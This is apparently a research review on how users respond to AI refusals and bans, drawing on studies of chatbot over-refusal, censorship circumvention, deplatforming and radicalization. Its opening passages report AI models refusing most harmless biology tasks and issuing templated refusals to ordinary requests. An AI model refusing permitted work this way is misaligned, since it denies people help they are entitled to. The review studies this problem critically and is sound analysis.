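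A third of the tasks were harmless. The strictest model must have refused more than 80 per cent of these, even if every task it answered was harmless, so a biologist who relied on it for harmless work would have met false refusals most of the time. Weidener and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at telling harmless tasks from dangerous ones, and no better at catching the dangerous ones, so more refusals do not always mean more protection. However, three of the 19 models failed to refuse even the tasks that Weidener and colleagues had written as ones any model should refuse, so a low refusal rate does not prove good judgement.

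Developers have tried to reduce false refusals by changing what they train models to do. Li and colleagues describe one approach, safe completion, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025. The model tries to meet the user's underlying need while leaving out dangerous details. It can do this by complying partially or redirecting the user. Li and colleagues found that 39 per cent of refusals already included some useful alternative content.

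Safe completion can help only when the model writes the response. Some providers also run a separate filter that can block a request regardless of what the model would have written. Li and colleagues encountered such blocks in about 2 per cent of their cases, and Jordan logged them separately because nothing in the conversation could lift them. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8 per cent of Anthropic's refusals had the same reason code, which suggests a few standard templates more than case-by-case reasoning. Training the model better doesn't help users blocked by such a filter. Developers would have to make the filter more accurate or exempt vetted users, as OpenAI does for some security work.

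### What people do afterwards

The studies so far measured reactions to a single response. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe what came before and after a refusal. They surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had been refused. They then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. They found harms and benefits at five stages.

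| Stage | Harm | Benefit, or what people thought would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectations beforehand | Users who saw the chatbot as a friend or ally later felt betrayed | An explanation of its limits at the start |
| The trigger | A chatbot mistook a remark about alcohol and ageing for a request for medical advice, and the user felt watched | A question about what the user meant |
| The wording | Flat refusals made people feel ashamed, while subtle changes of topic felt distant | Flat refusals were easy to recognise, and messages that blamed the system's limits felt kinder |
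| The referral | Standard advice to see a doctor felt patronising, and some feared that a crisis line would send the police | One user later thought the chatbot had been right to suggest professional help |
| The aftermath | One user felt that nobody could help | Some users came to accept the refusal, and one got some help from another chatbot |

People who turn to a chatbot in distress have more at stake than someone with a coding problem, so their reactions are probably among the stronger ones. One man said that when ChatGPT stopped talking to him, "I became very angry, very sad". He later came to think the referral was right, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user felt "kind of betrayed" but later decided that the chatbot was only a machine trying to be safe. In the survey, users and professionals rated examples of refusals as slightly harmful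 in the short term and roughly neutral in the long term. These ratings were unchecked guesses about other people's cases.

The person who turned to another chatbot switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which makes them a displaced user. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who met a flat refusal also rated themselves unlikely to use the chatbot again. They gave up nothing by saying so, and a subscriber with months of saved work may well stay. Still, these studies offer more evidence that refused users leave than they do for any other reaction.

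Some users also blamed someone for the refusals. The user who switched to Gemini saw flat refusals as a message from the company and compared the experience to institutional carelessness. Such a user has lost something, considers the loss unjust and holds somebody responsible for it. Tang and colleagues don't describe any user wanting to retaliate, but with only six user interviews they could easily have missed a rare reaction.

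A grievance has to last to make someone a malicious user, and these studies were too short to show whether the blame lasted. Participants spent about 15 minutes on Zheng and colleagues' study and eight on Cox and colleagues'. Pasch's data had only one vote per comparison, and Tang and colleagues' interviewees recalled their refusals in a single conversation. To find out, researchers would need to question the same users repeatedly over months and compare those who met false refusals with those who did not. They would also have to keep in touch with users who left in anger.

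## Do blocks on information push people into evading them?

Experiments with chatbots rarely record where users go after a refusal. Research on internet censorship can often track people who get around a national block, because they leave traces on the sites they reach. When governments have suddenly blocked services with millions of users, the results have varied widely. In one case, millions of people evaded the block within days, while in another, nearly half of a group of students never switched on a free evasion tool.

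### How a block on Instagram brought people to Twitter

The Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, has blocked Twitter on the mainland since 2009. On 29 September 2014, the government suddenly blocked Instagram too, reportedly to stop pictures of protests in Hong Kong from spreading. In a 2018 study of the aftermath, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts called the result a gateway effect, in which a block on one popular service leads people to adopt evasion tools that also open every other blocked site.

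The tools were mostly virtual private networks (VPNs). The day before the block, none of the ten most downloaded productivity apps for iPhones in China was a VPN. A day later, four of the top ten free productivity apps were VPNs, and one VPN had risen from 1,229th to sixth among all iPhone apps.

Hobbs and Roberts also sampled Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The block cut the average number of people posting each day from 6,368 to 3,376, or 53 per cent of the earlier level. They estimated that 8 to 16 million people got round the firewall to keep using Instagram, although that figure depends on assumptions about how many users tag their location.

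The people who stayed had received more likes and comments before the block than those who gave up, so they had more to lose by leaving. Instagram attracted no wave of new users from the mainland, although reactance theory would suggest that some people should have joined because the government had forbidden it. Habit explains this pattern better than anger does, though nobody asked these users how they felt, and some were surely annoyed.

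Tools that bypassed China's block on Instagram also gave access to Twitter, where new accounts from the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent on the day of the block. Earlier mainland Twitter users were an unusual group, with only 39 per cent having set Chinese as their language, compared with 80 per cent of the newcomers. Almost 80 per cent of the first accounts the newcomers followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. One newcomer said that Instagram had stopped working in China, but Twitter worked and they could follow Justin Bieber there.

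Only 1 per cent of the newcomers' first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3 per cent of established users' tweets, but by their second day the newcomers had begun to resemble established users. Hobbs and Roberts also looked at July 2017, when the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo died. About three times as many people discussed his death among those who had joined Twitter in the week after the Instagram block as among those who had joined in a normal week. Roughly six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so each was only about half as likely as an ordinary newcomer to discuss it. The block brought in people who were less interested in politics than usual, but so many joined that the total amount of political discussion still rose.

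### Evasion without a new block

Evasion can also surge when a government has blocked nothing new. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, studied the weeks after Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January 2020. The number of people tweeting in Chinese from the mainland rose by up to 40 per cent and later settled about 10 per cent above its old level. If that long-term rise applied to all mainland users, about 320,000 people joined Twitter because of the crisis. Of those who began following politically sensitive accounts, 88 to 90 per cent were still following them a year later.

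These readers looked up China's past leaders as well as the virus. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about those leaders rose by 42 per cent relative to the rest of Wikipedia. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the gateway effect, and they compared other languages to check whether a lockdown alone could explain it. Views of the equivalent pages in Persian and Russian, which were not blocked, fell by 18 and 10 per cent, but views in German and Italian rose by 21 and 17 per cent. Some of the increase in China may therefore have come from ordinary curiosity among people stuck at home.

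Anger at a new restriction can't explain the rise in evasion during the pandemic, because Twitter had already been blocked for more than ten years. The change was that people wanted information more. Downloads of unrestricted AI models could likewise rise because people have found a new use for them, rather than because they resent restrictions.

### A free tool that few students wanted

The Instagram study might suggest that people behind a firewall would get around it if they had the means. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this by giving away an evasion tool. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, set aside the 331 who already used such a tool, and randomly assigned the others to four groups.

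| Group | Students | Free evasion tool for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news for 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

Only 55 per cent of the students who got access alone ever activated the tool, although setting it up took less than a minute. Ignored messages do not explain this, because 86 per cent of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service, announced in the same way, activated it within a week. Students with access alone spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Even among students who used the tool actively, fewer than 5 per cent read foreign news regularly. These active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, with Google, YouTube and Facebook at the top.

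In the first phase of encouragement, newsletters told students about foreign news outlets, but this made no visible difference. In the second, students could earn $2.50 by answering a question whose answer was on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Among students who had activated the tool, time spent reading that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week, and Chen and Yang found that the increase persisted after the payments stopped. When the free period ended, about 23 per cent of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid to renew. They had apparently underestimated the value of the news before they tried it.

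These students behaved very differently from Instagram's users because most had grown used to Chinese services and had no foreign news habit for the firewall to interrupt. In terms of reactance theory, they had not lost a freedom they were used to exercising. Chen and Yang had also set aside the people keenest on uncensored access, who made up 22 per cent of the participants from the more prestigious university. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people with little interest in what is blocked, but poor evidence about people who already want it badly, a group that would include most would-be attackers.

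One episode in the study does look like reactance. In April 2016, some students noticed that the firewall had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders, and they spent significantly more time reading it. A new, visible block may attract more interest than an old one.

The experiment also tracked students' opinions. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a research centre at Stanford University, students with both access and encouragement reported 21.3 per cent lower trust in China's government. They were also 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. But Chen and Yang found no change in direct political action such as protesting. The students lost trust in an authority and some planned to leave, which is also the most common reaction among refused chatbot users.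 Protest is risky in China, though, so people with less to fear may not show the same restraint.

### Europe's ban on RT and Sputnik

Citizens of a democracy might be more likely to defy a block on a source of information, because they are used to reading what they like. On 2 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from television and the internet. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) analysed 677,780 tweets about the war by 146,633 users in seven European countries. Two of these, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, had not yet imposed such a ban and served as the comparison.

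The main analysis covers "connected" users, who before the ban had interacted with the outlets or with someone who had. Many things changed in Europe that fortnight, so Caesmann and colleagues compared the change among connected users in the EU with the change among unconnected ones, and subtracted the same difference for the two non-EU countries. By this measure, connected EU users posted 21.7 per cent less pro-Russia content after the ban. They had been posting about one pro-Russia tweet every two days, so this was roughly one fewer every nine days. Among all EU users, the fall was 13.6 per cent.

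The ban covered only the outlets, so anyone in the EU could still post in support of Russia. Some might have done so more often in protest, or to take over the outlets' audience. The people best placed to do that were those who had already posted in Russia's favour on at least four of the eight days before the ban. Their pro-Russia output fell by 14.5 per cent, and the most active posters got no more likes, replies or retweets per tweet than before.

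Caesmann and colleagues think that RT and Sputnik had supplied ready-made stories, and that finding material took more work without them. In support of this, EU users' tweets covered the outlets' five main topics of the day 17 per cent less often. Some people may instead have kept quiet for fear of being next. The study covers only two weeks on one platform, so it would have missed people who moved elsewhere or took longer to adapt. Without French users, the result for connected users is about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

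Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy in July 2025 to test whether the ban had damaged opinion of the EU. Everyone read about EU aid to Ukraine, and half also read about the ban. Those who read about the ban rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media 0.09 standard deviations lower. This effect is small and, with a p-value of .095, may not be real. The drop was concentrated among people who placed themselves in the political centre, but there were only 182 of them and the comparison was not planned. Trust in EU institutions hardly changed. If a restriction on AI reduced confidence by a similar amount, the loss would be hard to detect and much weaker than a grievance.

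### Brazil's ban on X

On 30 August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court ordered a ban on X, formerly Twitter, which had about 40 million users in the country. The order came after X refused court orders to remove accounts accused of spreading misinformation, many of them sympathetic to the former president Jair Bolsonaro. The ban lasted 39 days, until X complied.

*The Partisan Effects of Social Media Bans* (Ventura, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tracked 7,471 politically engaged users from June to December. Posting fell sharply, but right-leaning users were 5.8 times as active as left-leaning ones during the ban, after adjustment for each user's normal posting. Right-leaning users may still have posted less than usual. If left-leaning users had dropped to 10 per cent of their usual activity, for example, right-leaning users would have been at 58 per cent of theirs.

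Ventura and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The first is that people on the right could show loyalty to their side by staying, while people on the left could show respect for the court by leaving. The second is that a platform has less to offer people once their political allies have gone, so each departure encourages more. Together these could explain why the change outlasted the ban. About 9 per cent of the tracked users never came back, and three months later X in Brazil was still more conservative than before.

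The sample consists of people who often shared political news, so it probably exaggerates how partisan the typical Brazilian user was. A few may also have posted legally from abroad. Still, Brazil differed sharply from the EU, because its block on a whole platform became a test of political loyalty and one side largely ignored the block. Political blocks do not always have this effect. *Echo Chambers After the Ban* (Ventura, Barrie and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Golovchenko that found no partisan difference in who complied with Ukraine's 2017 block of the Russian social network VKontakte.

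### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is a closer comparison. Italy imposed it over privacy concerns, after many programmers had begun to rely on the service. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italy with other countries and estimates that Italian software developers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output recovered fairly quickly, while Google searches about VPNs rose.

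Evasion could explain the recovery, but developers could also have switched to other tools. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained available.

*Beyond Code* reports that searches for VPNs returned to their old level once Italy lifted its ban on ChatGPT. This is consistent with people wanting ChatGPT back rather than rebelling against the authorities. But they may have kept the tools, and a gateway effect could persist without further searches, because someone who has installed an evasion tool doesn't need to search for it again. The search data also don't show how many people went on to use one, or whether they were developers.

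### Which conditions apply to AI

Hobbs and Roberts expected gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden enough to disrupt a habit, the blocked service is hard to replace, and evasion is unlikely to be punished. A further condition, seen in Brazil, is that the block has become a partisan symbol.

Many AI restrictions are sudden. The researcher log4j lost access to Codex in the middle of a project, and the American export controls of June 2026 took two Anthropic models away from customers who had built work around them. These cases resemble the Instagram block. Leaving a dangerous ability out of a new model from the start is more like the old blocks in Chen and Yang's experiment, because nobody depends on the ability yet. China seems to have understood the difference when it slowed Google for years before blocking it outright in 2014, perhaps so that people would gradually stop relying on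 it.

Habit is more likely to push people into evading a restriction that removes more of the service. A developer who uses a coding assistant all day has a strong habit, and an account ban breaks it completely. A single refusal leaves the rest of the service working, so most people have little reason to go elsewhere. Specialists such as protein designers and security researchers are exceptions, because the refused requests may be most of their work.

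AI differs from Instagram most in that a chatbot is easier to replace. Millions of Chinese users took up evasion tools because no other service had their friends and photographs. A person who moves to another chatbot has not evaded anything or risked a penalty. The effect on safety depends on the replacement. A rival company's hosted chatbot comes with its own monitoring and limits, as Claude and Bard did for Italian developers. But if every large company refuses the same request, the remaining substitute is an open-weight model that nobody supervises, which is why Hugging Face's security team ended up with one. Coordinated restrictions are harder for an attacker to escape, but they also send more harmless specialists to unsupervised tools.

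It is less clear whether AI restrictions have become partisan symbols. Politicians and executives argue about them, and some developers advertise models as "guardrail-free", which suggests the lack of limits itself appeals to some people. No known study shows supporters of one party evading AI restrictions while their opponents comply. If that happened, Brazil's experience suggests the split could outlast the restriction.

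The comparison with AI fails for the second half of the gateway effect. Instagram's former users became more political because Twitter put them among strangers who were talking about Hong Kong. A downloaded model mostly responds to what its user asks and doesn't introduce them to strangers. The nearest equivalent would be the online communities where people exchange unrestricted models, but there seems to be no research on whether harmless newcomers pick up hostile aims there. Even a strong effect like the one in China would be weak evidence of danger, since discussing a dissident's death harms nobody.

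The censorship studies therefore suggest that blocks move most people to other tools rather than provoke them. If people keep those tools, later harmful use becomes harder to detect. Someone who downloads an unrestricted model to analyse a television's software will still have it years later, and if they then want to hurt somebody for an unrelated reason, no company will see what they ask it. OpenAI was able to flag the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack because she was using its service. The ban that followed did not stop her, but if she had used a model on her own computer, OpenAI would have had nothing to flag.

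## Do banned users become more hostile?

Researchers can't see what people ask a downloaded model, but they have studied whether bans make social media users more hostile by examining what banned users post publicly on the sites they move to. These studies mostly cover far-right and misogynist communities, where many people held hostile views before any ban, so they are better evidence about people who were already hostile than about people who became hostile because of a ban.

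### Twitter suspensions and hate speech on Gab

The strongest evidence of backlash is in *Banned* (Mitts, 2021), a study of Gab, a social network popular with the American far right that removes almost no content. Mitts collected posts by 93,004 Gab users and found Twitter accounts with the same screen names for 30,444 of them. Twitter suspended 2,200 of those accounts between September 2020 and February 2021. Only 745 of their owners posted on Gab during the study, so the estimates of backlash are based on those 745 people.

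Mitts trained software to rate the hate in each Gab post on a scale from 0 to 10. The suspended users' posts averaged 2.62 before the suspension and 0.54 more in the 30 days after it. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, because hate speech was increasing across Gab around the 2020 election and the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021.

To allow for this, Mitts used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in a group that did not go through the same event. Mitts gave each Gab user who still had a Twitter account a random pretend suspension date. In the 30 days after that date, these users' average rose by 0.29. If the suspended users would otherwise have followed the same trend, their suspension added 0.54 – 0.29 = 0.25 points, or about 10 per cent of their earlier average.

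Because the unsuspended users may have been milder to begin with, Mitts also compared each suspended user with the unsuspended user whose earlier Gab posts had the most similar level of hate.

| Period after the suspension | Extra hate, compared with all unsuspended users | Extra hate, compared with similar unsuspended users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 7 days | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| First 30 days | 0.25 | 0.45 |
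| First 60 days | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| First 90 days | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The comparison with similar users gives a larger effect, about 17 per cent over 30 days. Over 90 days, neither effect is statistically significant at the usual threshold, partly because other Gab users were also becoming more hateful. Even the largest effect is about a fifth of the standard deviation across posts.

The calculation assumes that the timing of the suspensions was arbitrary. If Twitter had acted just as people were becoming more extreme, their posts on Gab would have got worse anyway. Mitts argues that Twitter's rules changed so often, and were so unclear about much of the content, that the exact day of a suspension was largely chance. The data partly support this. Suspended users showed no clear increase in hateful tweets in the two months before Twitter acted, and their posts on Gab had followed the same trend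 as those of similar users.

But the suspensions peaked in late September 2020 and early January 2021, when Twitter was removing supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory and accounts linked to the attack on the Capitol. A QAnon supporter who lost an account that January had also just seen Donald Trump lose the presidency and his Twitter account. Random pretend dates can remove the effect of those weeks only if they cluster in the same weeks, and Mitts does not report that they did. Comparing suspended and unsuspended QAnon supporters on the same days would be a better test.

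The software may also have classified ordinary political posts as hateful. Its ratings matched those of human raters more than 90 per cent of the time, but the words that best predicted support for white supremacy included the hashtags #maga and #trump2020. A user's score could therefore have risen because they posted more about the campaign.

Even if the suspensions caused the whole rise, anger may not explain it. In the comparison with similar users, the increase was not significant in the first two days, and Mitts suggests that people may have become more extreme by spending time among extremists. The comparison with all users showed a jump on the first day, which fits anger better. The difference matters for AI because a banned user who downloads a model may be just as angry but has not joined a hostile community.

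### Reddit's mass ban of 2020

In June 2020, the discussion site Reddit closed about 2,000 of its forums (subreddits) over hate speech and other abuse. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) studied regular users of the 15 most popular banned forums. It compared their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban, using software that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The comparison group came from large forums that stayed open, such as r/politics.

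The three main results are percentages of different things:

| Result | What the percentage refers to |
| --- | --- |
| 15.6 per cent left Reddit | 2,577 of the 16,540 regular users |
| Toxicity fell by 4.1 per cent | The average score of the 13,963 who stayed, which went from 0.147 to 0.141 |
| 5 per cent became markedly more toxic | About 700 of the 13,963 who stayed |

Less than 2 per cent of the comparison group left in the same period, so the ban probably caused most of the departures. The people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, with an average toxicity of 0.167. Cima and colleagues could not follow them to other sites, so the 5 per cent excludes anyone who left angry.

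This 5 per cent are the people whose toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1, which is about 70 per cent of the whole group's average score. Cima and colleagues write that these people increased their toxicity by more than 70 per cent compared with their levels before the ban, but a person's own increase could be smaller or much larger. The 5 per cent would include someone who went from 0.30 to 0.41, a rise of 37 per cent, and someone who more than tripled their score by going from 0.05 to 0.16.

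This minority doesn't show up in the average because the other 95 per cent improved slightly as a group. If the scores of 5 per cent of people rise by at least 0.1, they add at least 0.005 to the overall average. Since the overall average still fell by 0.006, the average for the other 95 per cent must have fallen by at least about 0.012, twice the published improvement. A company that tracked only the overall average would conclude that its ban had worked and miss 700 people who had become much ruder.

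It is harder to say how many of the 700 were reacting to the ban. Most people's scores started close to zero, so they had far more room to rise than to fall. Someone who started at 0.15, for example, could rise by 0.25 but could not fall by that much. Large rises should therefore outnumber large falls even if scores change at random, and they did in the comparison group. People from the banned forums also wrote about half as many comments after the ban as the comparison group, and an average based on fewer comments varies more by chance.

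Still, chance is unlikely to explain everything. In one banned forum, almost 6 per cent of users had a change of more than 0.25 in either direction, compared with between 0.13 and 0.22 per cent in the forums that weren't banned. Cima and colleagues also found the minority when they looked only at people who commented often both before and after the ban. A resentful minority therefore probably exists, but it may well be smaller than 5 per cent. Some people might have risen by more than 0.1 without a ban, and Cima and colleagues don't report how many in the comparison group did.

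Most users who became much more toxic did not post more than before, which limited how many people they reached. Among everyone who stayed, 16 per cent became at least slightly more toxic and more active, while 38 per cent became less toxic and less active.

Reddit closed forums but left their users' accounts open, so some of these users had probably broken no rule themselves. They were in a similar position to a business that loses access to an OpenAI model because of one end user's suspicious traffic. The study does not separate them from those whose posts led to the ban.

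### What happens when banned users move

Other researchers have followed banned users to sites with fewer rules. Activity, audience and toxicity often changed in different directions.

| Move | Activity | Audience | Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/The_Donald to its own website | Fell | Fell | Rose |
| r/Incels to its own website | Fell | Fell | No clear change |
| Parler to similar networks | No clear change overall | Not measured | Not measured |
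| Twitter to Gettr | Much higher than among Gettr users who were still on Twitter | Not measured | About the same as among Gettr users who were still on Twitter |
| Reddit to Voat | Rose on Voat, but migrating users posted less than they had on Reddit | Not measured | Rose in Voat's general forums |

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied the first two moves, by a community that supported Donald Trump and one for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate and often blame women for it. The Trump community's moderators created a backup website in 2019, and its users largely moved there in February 2020, when Reddit stopped most of them from posting in the forum. When Reddit banned the incel forum in November 2017, a leading member created a website to replace it. After the moves, daily posts fell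 by 55 per cent in the Trump community and 73 per cent in the incel community. Both communities also had fewer active users and attracted fewer newcomers, which suggests that their audience shrank.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues identified 8,651 Trump supporters who used the same name on both sites. Among those with at least one toxic post before and after the move, the share of toxic posts rose by about 32 per cent. The increase among 286 incels was 10 per cent and not statistically significant.

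The share of toxic posts can rise while their number falls. In the Trump community as a whole, the toxic share of posts about its usual enemies rose by 42 per cent right after the move. If the number of posts about those enemies fell to 0.45 times its earlier level, as posting in general did, the number of toxic ones fell to 0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64 times its earlier level, a drop of about a third. The higher share may also have come from looser rules rather than anger, since Reddit's moderators could no longer discourage or remove such posts. Looser rules don't explain Mitts's results, because Gab had almost no moderation before or after the Twitter suspensions.

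Parler was a network popular with the far right that went offline in January 2021, when Amazon stopped hosting it after the attack on the Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from people who had agreed to let a research company track their browsing, so it included people who only read posts, whom the other studies of these moves miss. The chance that a Parler user visited a similar network on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones, which roughly cancelled out the decline in visits to Parler itself. With close substitutes available, the shutdown displaced these users without reducing their activity, but data on visits don't measure whether they became more hostile.

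Gettr is a Twitter imitation that attracted many right-wing users. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who were still on Twitter. On an average day, 53 per cent of the banned users were active on Gettr, against 10 per cent of the others. However, 69 per cent of the others were active on Twitter each day, so the banned users seem to have used Gettr about as much as they would otherwise have used Twitter. Their higher activity on Gettr therefore does not show that the ban made them more fanatical.

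The banned users' posts on Gettr were not significantly more toxic than the other group's. People with accounts on both networks were more toxic on Twitter than on Gettr, because on Twitter they could argue with political opponents. Much of the hostility may therefore depend on having somebody to attack. However, the sample consists of verified accounts, and prominent people may be more careful about what they write than most.

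*Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) looked at Voat, an imitation of Reddit with few rules, after Reddit banned several forums. Posts and comments in Voat's version of FatPeopleHate, a forum for mocking fat people, rose from 180 in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days after. But *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* found that people who moved to Voat from FatPeopleHate or a QAnon forum generally posted less than they had on Reddit.

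Ahmed also measured how much of each group's conversation was about moving, bans, censorship and similar complaints. In the FatPeopleHate group, that share fell from 11 per cent to 1.5 per cent, as most people went back to mocking fat people. In the QAnon group it rose, but only from 0.4 to 1.3 per cent. These figures are rough, because one person rated just 609 posts and comments across all the forums. They suggest that losing a forum did not become the main topic for either group, although people can hold a grievance without writing about it.

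The newcomers may have changed Voat for everyone else. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) studied six of its forums on ordinary subjects such as video games and jokes. Average toxicity there doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018, then levelled off. The researchers could not tell which newcomers came from banned forums, and Voat's loose rules may have attracted unpleasant people even without Reddit's bans. A site can become more hostile because hostile people gather there, even if no individual's views change.

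Bans can also affect people who keep their accounts. *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025) analysed the browsing of 12,400 American Twitter users around Trump's ban in January 2021. Visits to alternative sites rose at first, then tapered off. Use of alternative social networks increased mainly among people who read a lot of right-leaning news, while people who often read left-leaning news used Twitter more. The move to alternative sites fits the experiments in which people showed reactance after learning that others had lost a freedom, but many of the visitors may only have been curious about where Trump's supporters had gone.

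Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023) found in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming* that hate speech on Twitter jumped in the week after the Capitol attack, then stayed 10 to 15 per cent above its December level for two months. It rose much more on Gab. The attack and the bans came within days of each other, so we can't tell from these trends which one people were reacting to.

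### Bans that led people to a recovery forum

Bans may also help some people leave a hostile movement. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) studied r/exredpill, a Reddit forum for people who want to give up misogynist beliefs. The study measured activity there before and after Reddit acted against three misogynist forums. Reddit banned two of them, r/Braincels and r/MGTOW. At other times it only "quarantined" forums, hiding them from search results and showing visitors a warning.

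Activity in the recovery forum was 88 per cent higher after the r/Braincels ban, and 64 per cent higher after the r/MGTOW ban, than Russo and colleagues estimated it would have been without the bans. The quarantines had no reliable effect. Several checks suggest that the increase did not come from angry users attacking the forum. For example, two of the researchers read 200 comments by new arrivals and found that 94 per cent neither defended the misogynist movement nor attacked the forum.

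Few of the people who joined the recovery forum came from the banned forums. Russo and colleagues estimate that the bans led 46 extra users from r/Braincels and 21 from r/MGTOW to join, though each banned forum had had tens of thousands of users over its lifetime. More people may have had second thoughts, because some could have read the recovery forum without posting or joined under a new name. But posting there does not prove that someone has changed their mind.

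Russo and colleagues suggest that a ban breaks up friendships within a movement, while a quarantine leaves the group together and cuts it off from other views. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a firm restriction can harden people less than a mild one, at least when it breaks up a hostile group, which an AI company does not do by banning a lone user.

### From hostile posts to harmful acts

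Even a clear rise in toxic posts would be weak evidence that bans cause harm. The software that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used for the Trump and incel communities detects comments that are "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". People can write such comments without wanting to injure anybody, and someone planning an attack has good reason to stay polite in public. The researchers call the relationship between such signals and real-world harm "fuzzy", and say it is unclear whether halving the number of posts would be an improvement if each user became 10 per cent more toxic.

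Hostile posts sometimes come before violence. Mitts points out that the man who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 was an active Gab user and publicised the attack there. But Mitts's data from Gab contain 62 million posts, and almost none of the people who wrote them have attacked anyone. Counts of toxic posts don't measure how often hostility leads to violence, so the 5 per cent in the Reddit study is not an estimate of how many banned AI users would become malicious.

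### Losing an audience and losing a tool

AI bans lack much of what makes social media bans provocative. Someone banned from Twitter loses followers, friends and opponents, while someone banned from an AI service mostly loses a tool and any work or credit stored there. Banned social media communities often move to another site together, where members can tell each other that they are being persecuted. AI users usually lose access one at a time, in private, and may never meet another banned user. That could change if they formed their own forums or if a political movement took up their cause.

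But social media bans have a protective effect that AI bans lack. Someone who spreads hatred online needs an audience, and a ban takes much of it away even if it makes the person angrier. Buntain and colleagues report that Britain First, a far-right group, had 1.8 million followers on Facebook before its ban and 12,000 on Gab afterwards. A fraudster or hacker who uses AI does not need followers, so a ban limits the harm they can do only if they have no good substitute for the tool.

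## How often does a sense of injustice lead to violence or sabotage?

Researchers who study radicalization and crime have examined how a grievance can lead to an attack more directly than counts of hostile posts, which can't show how many banned users go on to hurt anyone. But most of these researchers study political extremists and convicted offenders, whose grievances usually concern their nation, their religion or their treatment by the state. A banned AI customer is in a very different position. The best-known comparable case in the technology industry is Sony's dispute with hackers over the PlayStation 3, which led to sabotage.

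### Three accounts of how a grievance causes harm

According to the theory of relative deprivation, people resent having less than they think they should, however much they have. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) distinguish three forms. People may think that their group is worse off than other groups, or that it lacks something it deserves, such as political power. They may also identify with a deprived group they don't belong to, which could explain why some terrorists are well-off and educated. A well-paid developer with several AI subscriptions might also feel deprived if OpenAI gave vetted access to a competitor and refused it to them. The Russian passport holders who lost their Claude accounts would have a complaint closer to the group grievances in this research, if nationality was the reason.

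The psychologist Arie Kruglanski puts more weight on humiliation. In his "quest for significance" theory, people need to feel that they matter, and exclusion or discrimination can take that feeling away. A violent movement may then attract them because it offers a way to matter again. Under the theory, violence also requires a story that justifies it and a network of people who believe that story. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite experiments, some with imprisoned terrorists in Sri Lanka and the Philippines, that linked feelings of insignificance to a need for certainty and to radicalization. A ban for "cyber abuse" might well humiliate a security researcher, but it does not supply the story or the network.

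The American criminologist Lawrence Sherman wanted to know why punishment makes some people offend less and others offend more. In American experiments on domestic violence, for example, arrest seemed to deter suspects who had jobs but made unemployed ones more violent. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, proposed that punishment backfires when it causes defiance. *Defiance Theory & Life Course Explanations Of Persistent Offending* quotes the definition, an increase in offending against the punishing community caused by "a proud, shameless reaction" to the punishment. Sherman thought that four conditions all had to hold:

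1. The offender considers the punishment unfair.
2. The offender has weak ties to whoever imposed it, or to the community they represent.
3. The offender feels that the punishment condemns them as a person and not just what they did.
4. The offender refuses to feel ashamed.

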